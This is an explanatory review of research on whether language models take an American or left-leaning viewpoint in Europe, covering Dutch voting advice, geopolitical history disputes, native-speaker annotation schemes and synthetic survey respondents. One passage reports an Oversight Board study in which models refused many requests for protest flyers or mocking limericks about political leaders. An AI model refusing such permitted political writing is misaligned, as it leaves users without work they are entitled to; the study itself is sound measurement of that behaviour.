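A model's own leanings may matter less to voters than whether it can match them with a suitable party. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with the voting advice websites Kieskompas and StemWijzer (*AP warns*, 2025). The authority asked the chatbots for the three parties that best matched each of 1,500 fictitious voters (Al Jazeera, *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns*, 2025).

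The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Four parties almost never came first, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*: the farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the orthodox Protestant SGP and DENK. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) notes that this happened even when a voter's answers exactly matched the positions of one of these parties.

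A voter who relied on such advice could end up supporting a party with quite different policies. The number of voters at risk is limited but not trivial. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 8.4% of those aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

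These results could mean that the models impose an American two-party system on Dutch politics, with one party for everyone on the left and one for everyone on the right. DENK is hard to place on a single left-right line because it votes with the left on many motions but is more traditional on culture than GroenLinks-PvdA. Weak knowledge of smaller parties could produce the same results, though. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest groups in the outgoing parliament, so the models may have read more about them.

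These explanations lead to different predictions. If fame is the cause, voters close to the VVD, another large party, should get the right advice more often than voters close to the SGP. If the chatbots use a single left-right line, they should do worst with voters who are left-wing on economics and conservative on culture, even when a large party represents them. A tester could also include each party's positions in the prompt. If the advice improved, that would suggest the chatbots had lacked knowledge of those positions.

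The chatbots also recommended the far-right PVV more often than they recommended any left-wing party, although the models in Chen and colleagues' study voted least like the PVV and FvD. A model whose own votes lean left can still recommend a far-right party to users.

### Disputes between states

Disputes between states directly test whether a model favours one country, but they need separate treatment because a model's view of the Opium War doesn't show where it stands among Danish parties. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) wrote neutral descriptions of 109 historical events and paired each with opposing accounts from two of four countries (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China). They asked four models which account was correct, without saying which country each came from. The models could also answer that both were equally correct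 or that both were wrong.

GPT-4o mini chose the American account over the Chinese one in 81% of its answers, and over the Soviet and British ones in 76% each. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also preferred the American account to the Chinese one (71%) and the Soviet one (64%). Llama 4 Maverick and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 showed much weaker preferences between the American and Chinese accounts, and most often answered that both were equally correct.

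The British comparison is the most relevant for Europe, because a general Western bias wouldn't explain a preference for the American account over the British one. Qwen also chose the American account there, in 61% of its answers. But this comparison covers only 11 events, with three answers per model for each, and has no standard for how often a model should choose the American account. If that account is the more accurate one in eight of the 11 disputes, an accurate model would choose it 73% of the time.

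The preference also depended on the prompt. When Salnikov and colleagues labelled the accounts with their countries, GPT-4o mini's preference for the American account over the British one rose to 91%, but GigaChat's preference for the American account over the Chinese one fell from 71% to 14%. Asking for an unbiased answer changed little. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time, so a persona can override their default preference for the American account.

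*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) appears to show the opposite. The study is by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board tested ten models on leaders and governments in five places that punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States). The prompts, all in English, asked for a protest flyer or a mocking limerick. The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

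The averages don't show how much the models differed. Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and 1% about permissive ones, GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of both, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places despite its free speech, so local law can't fully explain the refusals.

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) is about which criticism models will write, not their opinions of the leaders. A model that refuses to write a flyer against the king of Thailand may still disapprove of him. When the Oversight Board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protests in restrictive places, but 57% of those answers mentioned risk, compared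 with 12% of the equivalent answers about permissive places.

The two studies are therefore compatible, because Salnikov and colleagues measured which side's account of a dispute a model favors, while the other study measured which requests it refuses. A model can favor the American account of the Korean War and still refuse to mock Xi Jinping. Only Llama 4 Maverick was tested in both studies, and it didn't strongly favor the American accounts.

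### An American viewpoint or a left-leaning one?

The tests on European parties and candidates mostly show that models lean left, or at least away from the radical right, but they don't show that the models' viewpoint is American. A Spanish Socialist and an American Democrat would both choose Sánchez over Santiago Abascal of Vox, so a model that does the same could resemble either.

The little evidence that might separate the two doesn't fit an American Democrat very well. Someone with typical Democratic views should look progressive on culture, and moderate on economics in Norway, where even the Conservatives accept tax-funded health care. But the models agreed most with Norway's far left and looked culturally moderate in the Netherlands. A tendency to vote "for" could distort both results, so they are weak evidence against an American viewpoint.

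The models also don't seem loyal to the American government. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers about American leaders and institutions in only 3% of the 31 cases where it gave an opinion. But many Americans would have answered the same way in March 2026.

Of these studies, only the history study found a direct preference for the American side, and only two of its four models showed it consistently. A left-wing lean could still have American origins. For example, it could come from English-language preference data, which shifted models' opinions in other languages in Weeber and colleagues' experiment. That would explain where the lean came from, but it would not make each opinion an American one.

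A better test would use motions on which the American and the European left disagree. A tester could show plain-language versions of a few hundred Dutch motions to samples of American Democrats and GroenLinks-PvdA voters, and keep the motions on which the two groups clearly differ. The model would then vote on these motions in Dutch. Siding with the Democrats would suggest an American viewpoint, and siding with the Dutch voters would suggest a left-leaning one. The Democrats should favour about half of the motions and the Dutch voters the other half, so that a tendency to vote yes doesn't push the model towards either group.

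## Having native speakers judge the text

The tests so far compare a model's answers with existing data, such as reference answers, survey results or votes in parliament, so they can only find faults that their questions cover. A Dane who reads a whole post by Mette, the invented warehouse worker from Aarhus, can notice that she worries about the wrong things, such as health insurance, even if no test has a question about them. Automatic comparisons of real and generated posts, like the one in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025), measure features such as word overlap, length, topic and emotion, and Mette's post could match real Danish posts on all of these. To catch her mistake, a tester needs native annotators, people from the country concerned who read and label model text.

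### Questions written by Danes

*DAKULTUR* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and van der Goot, 2025) had 63 Danes test three models. Participants wrote prompts meant to require some understanding of Danish culture, such as whether you can turn left on a bicycle at a traffic light, or what you do with a single 25-year-old (Danes traditionally throw cinnamon at them). They accepted or rejected each model's answer and could add a comment. Five other Danish speakers removed prompts that didn't depend on Danish culture, which left 1,038 judged answers.

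All three models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Two were trained on instruction-following data translated into Danish. The third, SnakModel, was also trained on ordinary Danish text.

| Measure | Base Llama 2 plus translated instructions | Chat Llama 2 plus translated instructions | SnakModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that Danes accepted (%) | 13.9 | 15.0 | 42.4 |
| Score on Danish proverbs | 49.1 | 57.3 | 71.1 |
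| Score on Danish citizenship tests | 58.5 | 55.6 | 71.9 |
| Score on questions translated from English | 64.4 | 62.5 | 64.7 |

The models scored almost the same on the translated questions, but Danish readers accepted nearly three times as many answers from SnakModel as from the others. SnakModel also scored highest on the proverbs and citizenship tests, so an automatic test made from Danish material can detect some of what the readers noticed, though three models are too few to show how much.

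Participants rejected answers mostly for wrong or missing facts, which are gaps in country knowledge, and almost never for bad Danish. The study provides little evidence about viewpoint, because participants avoided politically and morally charged subjects even though they were anonymous. A tester who wants to measure viewpoint has to assign participants those subjects.

Each answer also had only one judge, the person who asked the question, so nobody knows how often another Dane would have disagreed. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues recruited mainly through universities and colleges and got too few people from Jutland and southern Denmark. All three models build on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so the 42% can't be assumed to hold for current models.

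### Errors of local realism

The most direct evidence of American-centrism in simulated users would come from a study in which Europeans read posts by simulated users from their own country and say what made the posts seem fake. No published study seems to report an American viewpoint as the giveaway in a European language other than English, but two studies come fairly close.

In *MEDAL* (2025), models played the human user in conversations with chatbots in six languages. Annotators read 100 conversations per language and rated how human these users sounded from 1 to 5. Most languages had two annotators, but German and Spanish had only one because of a lack of people with professional-level skills. The problems *MEDAL* describes are that simulated users slipped into the chatbot's role or mixed in other languages. A single score for sounding human can't show whether a user also sounded American.

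*DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match, though the relevant evidence is only in annotators' remarks. The researchers needed realistic conversations to train software that removes personal data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 147 of them in English, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and calls to a health insurer, and set most of them in British cities. It then translated them into ten languages, including Finnish, French, German, Italian and Polish, and moved the setting to a suitable city, for example from London to Berlin. The prompt for this step covered names, streets, institutions and the health care system. Annotators who knew the new cities corrected the results and rated them from 1 to 5.

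The annotators gave high ratings for grammar and spelling (4.5) and fluency (4.3), and slightly lower ones for the adaptation of names and places (4.2). Their comments were less favourable. Address formats, expressions of time, greetings and references to institutions "frequently reflected English conventions rather than local norms". Some references to health care and insurance were unrealistic. Foreign tourists spoke the local language flawlessly when reporting thefts to the police, and speakers in German, French and Spanish switched between the formal and informal "you".

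Roller and colleagues don't count these remarks, so we don't know how common each error was. The foreign conventions were also British, since the conversations had started out in Britain. The remarks show that a foreign setting can survive translation even when the model is told to replace it, and that readers notice. A model writing directly in German as a German might not make the same mistakes.

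Annotators' corrections changed 7.9% of the German text on average, but only 0.8% of the French and 0.6% of the Portuguese. The German annotators were probably more thorough, since Gemini's German is unlikely to be ten times worse than its French. Because a conversation could have as few as one annotator, we can't tell from these figures whether a heavily corrected text was bad or its annotator was strict.

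### Telling machine text from human text

Many more studies have asked readers whether a person or a machine wrote a text, and the results conflict. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human-written news texts from machine-written ones. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages.

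The readers explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues wanted to know how well people can do at best, so they used 19 native speakers who all worked or studied in language technology. These readers also mostly saw a human text and a machine text side by side and only had to say which was which. Some of the results:

| Text | Shown as | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Italian news, GPT-4o | Pairs | 100% |
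| Italian news, a small model tuned for Italian | Pairs | 88% |
| Russian news | Pairs | 100% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 80% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia articles | Pairs | 50.7% |
| Arabic tweets | Single texts | 50.1% |

The tweets are most relevant to simulating social media users, because they are short and readers saw them one at a time. One person judged all 900 tweets, which were in four Arabic dialects. For the Gulf dialect, this reader correctly identified 81% of the human tweets and 29% of the machine tweets, so they usually answered "human". An overall accuracy near 50% can hide this tendency, so testers should report the two figures separately.

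Wang and colleagues also looked at how readers recognized the machine texts. Human texts had more concrete detail, such as exact dates, figures and the names of people and institutions, and they varied more in length, structure and tone. Machine texts lacked regional, cultural and religious nuance. Readers noticed this lack of nuance in Arabic, Japanese, Hindi, Kazakh and Chinese, but Wang and colleagues don't list Italian or Russian. That would fit a general Western bias, which an Italian reader might not notice. When Wang and colleagues explained the differences in the prompt, the new texts fully or partly closed the gap in over half of the cases, but cultural nuance remained difficult.

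Little of this evidence covers small European languages. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study with readers of Czech, says there was no earlier work on Czech or a similarly small language. It also says that past experiments differ in almost every respect, so one can only guess why their results conflict.

Testers have to ask native speakers about the country separately from whether a machine wrote the text. A text that passes as human can still describe an American life, and an obviously machine-made one can be thoroughly Danish.

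### Whether locals judge better than outsiders

The little available evidence doesn't confirm that Danes would be better than foreigners at spotting a simulated Dane. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) showed 20 articles about South Africa to 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries. Ten articles were real, and the other ten were fakes that GPT-4o had made from them. Participants rated every article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

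Schlippe and colleagues report the average distance from the ideal rating. South Africans were closer to it on the real articles (1.59 points off, compared with 2.08 for the others) but further from it on the fakes (2.49 compared with 2.19). Converting these errors back into average ratings gives a simpler picture:

| Readers | Real articles | Fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
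| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the fake articles slightly more believable than the real ones. South Africans rated everything higher, so their ratings were closer to 5 for real news but further from 1 for fake news. Their apparent skill at recognising real news therefore mostly reflects greater trust, as Schlippe and colleagues partly acknowledge.

South Africans cited their local knowledge as a reason much more often than the others, who relied more on writing style. But they cited it equally often when they were right and when they were wrong (15.5% in both cases).

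The task was harder for locals than spotting a false Dane would be. In the published example, the fake added anonymous insiders and a secret grudge to a real story about a police commissioner, and living in South Africa doesn't help anyone check those details. A Dane would know that workers in Denmark don't lose their health care along with their job, which would help in spotting a false Dane. The study compared true articles with false ones, not local viewpoints with foreign ones, so it is only weak evidence against using native readers, but it is a good reason to check that they have an advantage.

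To check how well Danish readers spot American details, the tester can take some real Danish posts, change one detail in each to its American equivalent, and count how many of the changes the readers find. A few Swedes or Americans who read Danish well can do the same task. If they find as many as the Danes do, being Danish does little to help a reader find that kind of error.

### Setting up the reading

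1. **Choose the readers.** A native annotator should have grown up in the country, speak its language as a first language and have lived there recently. Language alone is not enough, since a Parisian may miss errors about health insurance in Geneva. Readers should also differ in age, region, education and party choice. The Danish study asked participants where they had grown up, which is more useful here than citizenship.
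2. **Collect human texts for comparison.** They should match the model's texts in topic, length and type. Posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are the safest, because later ones may be machine-made, but the model then has to write about the news of that time.
3. **Mix them blind.** About half of the texts should be human, in random order and identical formatting, without usernames or links. Readers shouldn't know the proportion. They should also see texts one at a time, because a pair invites them to look for the machine.
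4. **Ask open questions first.** Readers say where they think the writer lives and why, in their own words, before they see any labels. Otherwise a label such as "foreign viewpoint" tells them what to look for. The question of whether a machine wrote the text comes last.
5. **Use several readers per text.** Three is a sensible minimum, and they should work independently. Viewpoint probably needs more, because readers disagree about it more than about facts.
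6. **Keep sessions short.** Loth and colleagues found that accuracy fell after about 30 texts in a row. Their participants averaged just over two judgements each, so this finding must come from a small minority, but 20 to 30 texts is still a reasonable limit.

The answers to the open question are worth reading even when the labels are clear. An answer such as "She sounds like someone explaining Denmark to tourists" may describe a fault that nobody had thought to check for.

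### A coding sheet

The closest thing to an existing scale for American-centrism comes from research on model editing, which changes single facts inside a trained model. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) had GPT-J, a small model, write short biographies before and after such an edit. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts for seven flaws, including "Anglo-centrism". They scored each flaw −1 if it was more present before the edit, 1 if it was more present afterwards and 0 if there was no difference.

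All three annotators agreed on Anglo-centrism in only 63.9% of pairs, the lowest figure of the seven flaws, compared with 78.6 to 92.9% for the others. The definition may explain the low agreement, because it covers a focus on the United States or Britain, false claims about the English language, random American news, the legitimising of conservatism and its ties with the church, and even a mention of Britain when the subject is British. The annotators were also all based in the United States, where American assumptions are hardest to notice.

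*BLEnD* (2024), the test of everyday knowledge that Han and colleagues used, has more clearly separated labels. Its annotators judged answers about their own country and could mark an answer as unnatural language, a stereotype, partly correct or "different country's view".

Viewpoint needs its own label, separate from factual accuracy. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) marked whether a response took the position of an insider or an outsider to a culture, and told the judge to ignore whether it was correct. "Danes pay for hospitals through their taxes" is true, but a Dane writing to other Danes would say "we", or more likely wouldn't mention it. A simulated Dane who keeps explaining Denmark has an outsider's viewpoint, even if the explanations are accurate.

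These ideas lead to a sheet with four labels. A text can have several of them or none.

| Label | Mark it when | Example in a Danish post | Don't mark it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The text states something false about a country | The Danish parliament has 435 members (it has 179; the US House of Representatives has 435) | The text only assumes something false |
| Foreign viewpoint | The writer sees the matter as someone from another country would | Argues for tax-funded hospitals as if this were a bold new idea | You merely disagree with the opinion |
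| Wrong circumstances | The text takes for granted conditions that don't exist in the country | Saves for a daughter's university tuition in Aarhus | The condition is rare but real |
| Unnatural language | A native speaker wouldn't put it that way | "I slutningen af dagen", a literal translation of "at the end of the day" | The writer uses slang or makes ordinary typing errors |

For every label, the reader also records three things:

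- **The exact words.** *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of how well models find cultural errors, stores each error as an unbroken stretch of the original text with an explanation. A checker's comment can overrule it. Exact words show whether two readers objected to the same thing.
- **The country that the error fits.** The choices are the United States, another named country, several countries and none in particular. Only the first supports American-centrism. A British greeting in a German phone call doesn't.
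- **How sure the reader is.** A reader who is unsure whether Danish parents ever pay tuition should say so and not look it up until later.

The native speakers use a separate box to record whether the text is about the United States at all, much as Mor-Lan and colleagues had their judge record mentions of the American answer separately from errors.

Halevy and colleagues' three-point scale is useful for a second round. Readers see two posts on the same topic, one by a human and one by a model, without knowing which is which. They say whether the first is more American, the second is, or neither is. This is easier than deciding how American a single post must be to count as American.

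### Measuring agreement

Two readers who both rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when two readers always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Suppose Anna and Bo each read 100 posts and decide whether to mark "foreign viewpoint":

| | Bo marks it | Bo doesn't | Total |
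|---|---|---|---|
| Anna marks it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Anna doesn't | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 10 + 75 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Anna uses the label on 20% of posts and Bo on 15%. If they did so independently, both would mark a post 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the time, and neither would 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.71, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 ≈ 0.48

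So 85% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Halevy and colleagues report only percentages, so their 92.9% agreement for racism could be high partly because nearly all the pairs scored 0.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction. Suppose Anna and Bo also disagree on 15 posts about "unnatural language", again 10 and 5, but both mark 40 posts and neither marks 45. Observed agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.70. The readers disagreed equally often, and only the frequency of the label changed. Pawar and colleagues consider kappa unreliable for rare labels for this reason and use positive agreement instead, which ignores the posts that neither reader marked:

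positive agreement = 2 × both / (2 × both + only Anna + only Bo)

For "foreign viewpoint" this is 20 / (20 + 10 + 5), or about 0.57, and for "unnatural language" it is 80 / 95, or about 0.84. A tester should publish the four counts so that anyone can calculate either measure. For three or more readers, Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure to kappa.

Agreement on one task also doesn't show that annotators will agree on another. Roller and colleagues report an alpha of 0.87 for marking personal data in the English conversations, not for judging local realism.

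Native speakers should label the text before they see anyone else's labels. Pawar and colleagues had a model assign the labels and then asked two people whether each label was correct, a method that makes it easy to agree with the model. Even so, one accepted all the "insider" labels in the sample, while the other accepted only 75%.

High agreement among readers doesn't prove that they are right. An article from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes experiments in which people shared the mistaken belief that informal language and references to family life were signs of a human writer. Danish readers could likewise share a false belief about how people in another part of Denmark live. Factual errors and wrong circumstances can and should be checked against outside sources afterwards.

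### Suspicion, disagreement and real talk about America

Readers who suspect that a machine wrote a text look for faults, and they will find some in human texts too, so the human half of the sample serves as a baseline. Suppose readers mark a foreign viewpoint in 30% of 200 model posts and 12% of 200 human posts. The 30% alone would greatly overstate the problem, because the model's rate is 18 percentage points above the human rate, with a margin of error of about eight points.

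This correction works only if readers are equally suspicious of both kinds of text. If they recognise the model's posts by their tidy structure, they may search those posts harder for signs of a foreign viewpoint. The tester can check for this by looking only at posts that readers took for human. If the model's posts still get more "foreign viewpoint" labels, suspicion is unlikely to be the cause. This check will probably underestimate the difference, though, because it excludes the posts that readers recognised as fake, which include the most American ones.

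Europeans often talk about American politics, so the human posts are also needed as a baseline. A Dane who is angry with Donald Trump about Greenland is writing from a Danish viewpoint, and a judge would record an American topic on the sheet but no fault. If the post said "our president", the judge would give it the label for foreign viewpoint. A simulated population can still talk about America too much even if no single post is wrong, and the only way to detect this is to compare its share of American topics with the share in comparable human posts.

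Disagreement between readers from the same country is sometimes a useful result. A voter for the Danish People's Party and a student in Copenhagen may differ on whether a post about gender sounds Danish, and both could be right about the Danes they know. A majority vote would hide this difference, and in a sample recruited through universities the student's view would usually win. It is better to publish how the votes split and compare readers by age, region and party. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found slightly higher acceptance among younger participants and those from the capital region, so the choice of readers can change the result.

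### Using a model as the reader

Human reading is slow and expensive, so testers will want to give the sheet to a language model. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.7 to 0.9 with human ratings for stories in Indonesian, Chinese and Arabic, on which the human readers mostly agreed. For stories in English about the same cultures, on which the readers agreed less, some correlations were zero or negative. A model judge may therefore be least dependable on viewpoint, the label that most needs a second opinion.

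A model used as a judge can also focus on the wrong problems. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) examined how GPT-5.4 criticised translations from Russian. Only a small share of its complaints concerned the culturally loaded passages, which were memes selected by an audience. A smaller model then compared those complaints with expert analyses of the memes, and rated most of the complaints as too harsh and few as relevant to the real difficulty. This comparison also relied on a model, and newer judges may do better.

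GPT-3.5 matched the human labels for Anglo-centrism in 87.7% of Halevy and colleagues' pairs, but agreeing with any one of the three annotators counted as a match. The annotators disagreed on more than a third of the pairs, so this test was easy to pass. Anyone who wants to use a model to judge Danish text should first have Danes label a few hundred texts, then check for each of the four labels whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with one another.

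## Simulating survey respondents in Europe

To check whether a thousand simulated Danes would answer a poll as real Danes do, researchers ask a model questions that real people have already answered and compare the results. Native readers can't judge this, although they can say whether one simulated Dane is believable. If the answers matched well enough, a model could replace some surveys, which are slow and expensive and which fewer Europeans now agree to take.

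### From a real respondent to a synthetic one

Researchers usually base a synthetic respondent on a real survey participant. They describe the participant's age, sex, education and other characteristics in a few sentences and ask the model to answer as that person. After repeating this for every participant, they weight the answers so that the sample matches the population, as a pollster would.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the idea of algorithmic fidelity to describe when this works. A model has algorithmic fidelity if its answers depend on a person's background in the same way as real people's answers do. The reasoning behind it fits in one formula:

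P = P × P(vote | background)

The first factor on the right is how common a background is, and the second is how people with that background vote. The people who write most online text aren't typical of any country, so a model's implied mix of backgrounds will be wrong. This doesn't matter if the researcher takes the backgrounds from a real survey, because the model then only has to supply the second factor.

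Argyle and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to simulate participants in American election surveys from 2012, 2016 and 2020. They counted every vote as either Republican or Democratic, and the simulated vote shares closely matched the real ones.

Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, give several reasons why this success might not carry over to Germany. Models have been trained on far less German text than English. German voters also switch parties more readily, and some vote tactically to help a small party into parliament. A German's view on one issue is a weaker predictor of their view on another than an American's is, so a model might wrongly apply American political divisions to Germans.

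German votes are also harder to predict because there are more parties to choose from. A random guess is right half of the time with two parties, but only 17% of the time with six. Lower accuracy for German voters than for American ones therefore does not by itself show that a model treats Germans as Americans.

### Three standards of success

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, distinguish three standards that a synthetic sample can meet or miss:

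- **Individual answers.** Does each synthetic respondent answer like the real person behind the description?
- **Overall distribution.** Do the answers have the right average, spread and shape?
- **Relations between groups.** Are the differences between, for example, young and old people or Danes and Poles about right?

Suppose a survey asks 100 people in Copenhagen and 100 in rural Jutland whether petrol should cost more. In Copenhagen 70 say yes, and in Jutland 30 do. Three models then simulate the same 200 people. Model A answers yes for a random half of each group. Model B produces the right number of yeses in each group but assigns them to people at random. Model C gives everyone the most common answer in their group.

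| | Yes in Copenhagen | Yes in Jutland | Yes overall | Difference between groups | People answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70 | 30 | 50% | 40 points | |
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Model B | 70 | 30 | 50% | 40 points | 58% |
| Model C | 100 | 0 | 50% | 100 points | 70% |

(Model B's 58% is what chance would produce on average: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3.)

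All three models get the overall distribution right. Model A completely misses the divide between city and country. Model C is the best at predicting individuals, but its simulated Copenhageners and Jutlanders disagree completely, when in reality 30 people in each group side with the other. Model B represents both groups accurately but predicts individuals' views poorly.

The right standard depends on the purpose. A newspaper that only wants the national figure could use any of these models, while a party deciding where to campaign would need Model B. Model C would suit a researcher filling in answers that participants left blank. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on German survey data for this task.

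### The 2024 European Parliament elections

In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) tested models on the June 2024 European Parliament election, whose result wasn't in the models' training text. They took descriptions of 26,047 eligible voters in all 27 EU countries from a 2023 round of the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and two other models whether each person would vote and for whom.

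One of these voters was a 28-year-old woman with a degree who lived in a big German city, was very interested in politics and placed herself on the centre-left. The prompt also stated her class, employment and views on the EU. It listed the main parties, so the model didn't have to know which ones were standing.

In a talk also called *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde (2025) reported that GPT-4 Turbo, given the full description in English, predicted an average turnout of 83%, when the actual figure was 49%. It picked the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. Its predictions of the parties' vote shares were off by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, and the errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing.

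The quality of the predictions depended on three things:

- **Country.** GPT-4 Turbo did better in western countries with widely used languages and worse in eastern countries with Slavic ones.
- **Language.** The researchers also wrote prompts in German, French, Polish, Swedish and Slovak. Turnout predictions mostly got worse, except in Poland, where they were already bad. Predictions of vote shares also got worse in German and Swedish but slightly better in French and Polish.
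- **Information.** Without the person's political interest, left-right position and views on the EU, the predictions were even worse, whatever the language.

Meta's Llama 3.1 overestimated turnout even more but had smaller errors on vote shares. Mistral 7B mostly failed to give a usable answer.

Some of the turnout error probably comes from the survey rather than the model. People who agree to answer questions about the EU are more likely than others to vote, and the researchers compared the predictions with the election results, not with how the participants voted. But the model also seems to have missed some national circumstances. Belgium and a few other countries have compulsory voting, but this made no difference to the model's turnout predictions.

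Little of this looks like American-centrism. Only about two thirds of eligible Americans vote even in presidential elections, so a model that assumed American turnout should have predicted less than 83%. The poor results in eastern Europe fit a simpler explanation, that models learn less about countries with less text online.

### German voters

In their earlier study of Germany, von der Heyde and colleagues described participants in the 2017 German Longitudinal Election Study to GPT-3.5, including each person's attachment to a party and views on issues such as immigration. They then compared the model's predictions with the votes participants had reported. The model predicted votes for the Greens and the Left too often. It did well on typical voters, such as committed supporters of one party, but missed the mix of considerations that decides many other people's votes.

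Von der Heyde and colleagues had suspected that models would apply American political divisions to Germans, but their experiment tested whether the method works and did not examine why it fails. The models may have predicted too many votes for the Greens and the Left because of the general lean to the left that models also show when they vote on European motions. The excess is weak evidence of an American viewpoint, since the United States has no major party like either.

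Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, looked for the cause inside 14 small models. They found the parts of each model that make it more likely to name a particular German party, then measured how strongly different voter descriptions activated them. Changing the voter's age, education or politics in a description shifted the balance between parties less than those traits do among real Germans. For some models, rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed the predicted vote considerably.

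### What Germans worry about

A vote is a choice from a short list, so it reveals little about how a simulated German sees the country. In *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024) used the same election study's open question about the most important problem facing Germany today.

They described each participant in German by age, gender, education, vocational training, region and preferred party. To compare the models' answers with the real ones, they labelled 1,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest into 16 topics. The real Germans used about two words on average, while the models used between 26 and 44.

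For November 2019, Llama 2 and Mixtral came fairly close to the real distribution of topics, with Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.28 and 0.29 (0 would be a perfect match). Google's Gemma scored 0.62, mostly because 42% of its answers were about COVID-19, which was not yet known, even though the prompt stated the month and year.

Ma and colleagues then tested Llama 2 on ten rounds of the survey, up to 2021. Its answers reflected the pandemic but exaggerated its effect. In spring 2020, 92.4% of its simulated Germans named health policy, while the real answers were much more varied. Ma and colleagues write that the model's answers matched worse when Germans disagreed more, but the correlation they report (−0.35) implies the opposite, and ten rounds are too few to show either.

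Llama 2 matched supporters of the Greens and the Left better than supporters of the far-right AfD. Ma and colleagues took into account how varied each party's supporters were, so the gap was not just because the AfD's supporters are harder to predict.

Their last experiment casts doubt on the reasoning behind algorithmic fidelity. When the model was told only someone's region, its answers differed far more between regions than Germans' answers do. A model that had learned how opinions depend on background should have produced the modest regional differences that exist in Germany. The table shows how strongly each characteristic was linked to the answers, from 0 (no link) to 1.

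| Characteristic | Real survey | Model told only this | Model told all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Preferred party | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Gender | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 seems to have treated any personal detail in the prompt as relevant to the answer. A researcher who described people only by region would therefore conclude from its answers that Germany is deeply divided along regional lines.

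This study could have detected American worries in the simulated answers, but its 16 topics were too broad. If a simulated German feared losing health insurance along with a job and a real German complained about waiting times, both answers would presumably count as "health policy". Anyone repeating the study could have Germans read the full answers and mark the worries that make no sense in Germany.

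### An early test on the European Social Survey

*Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (Geng, He and Trotta, 2024) reports one of the first simulations to compare European countries and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers described 16,132 participants from Germany, Greece, Bulgaria and Italy by gender, birth year and country, and asked the models how far they agreed with nine statements.

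GPT-3.5 often came close to the real average, but its answers varied far too little. Simulated women of different ages gave almost identical answers on whether the government should reduce income differences. Reversing the order of the answer options noticeably changed the results for some statements, and it was impossible to predict which order would come closer to the real survey.

Adding the person's occupation reduced the error in 22 of 36 combinations of statement and country, which could easily be chance. But it made a large difference for GPT-4o on one statement, that gay people should be free to live as they wish. The error for its simulated Germans fell from 1.37 points to 0.33 on a five-point scale.

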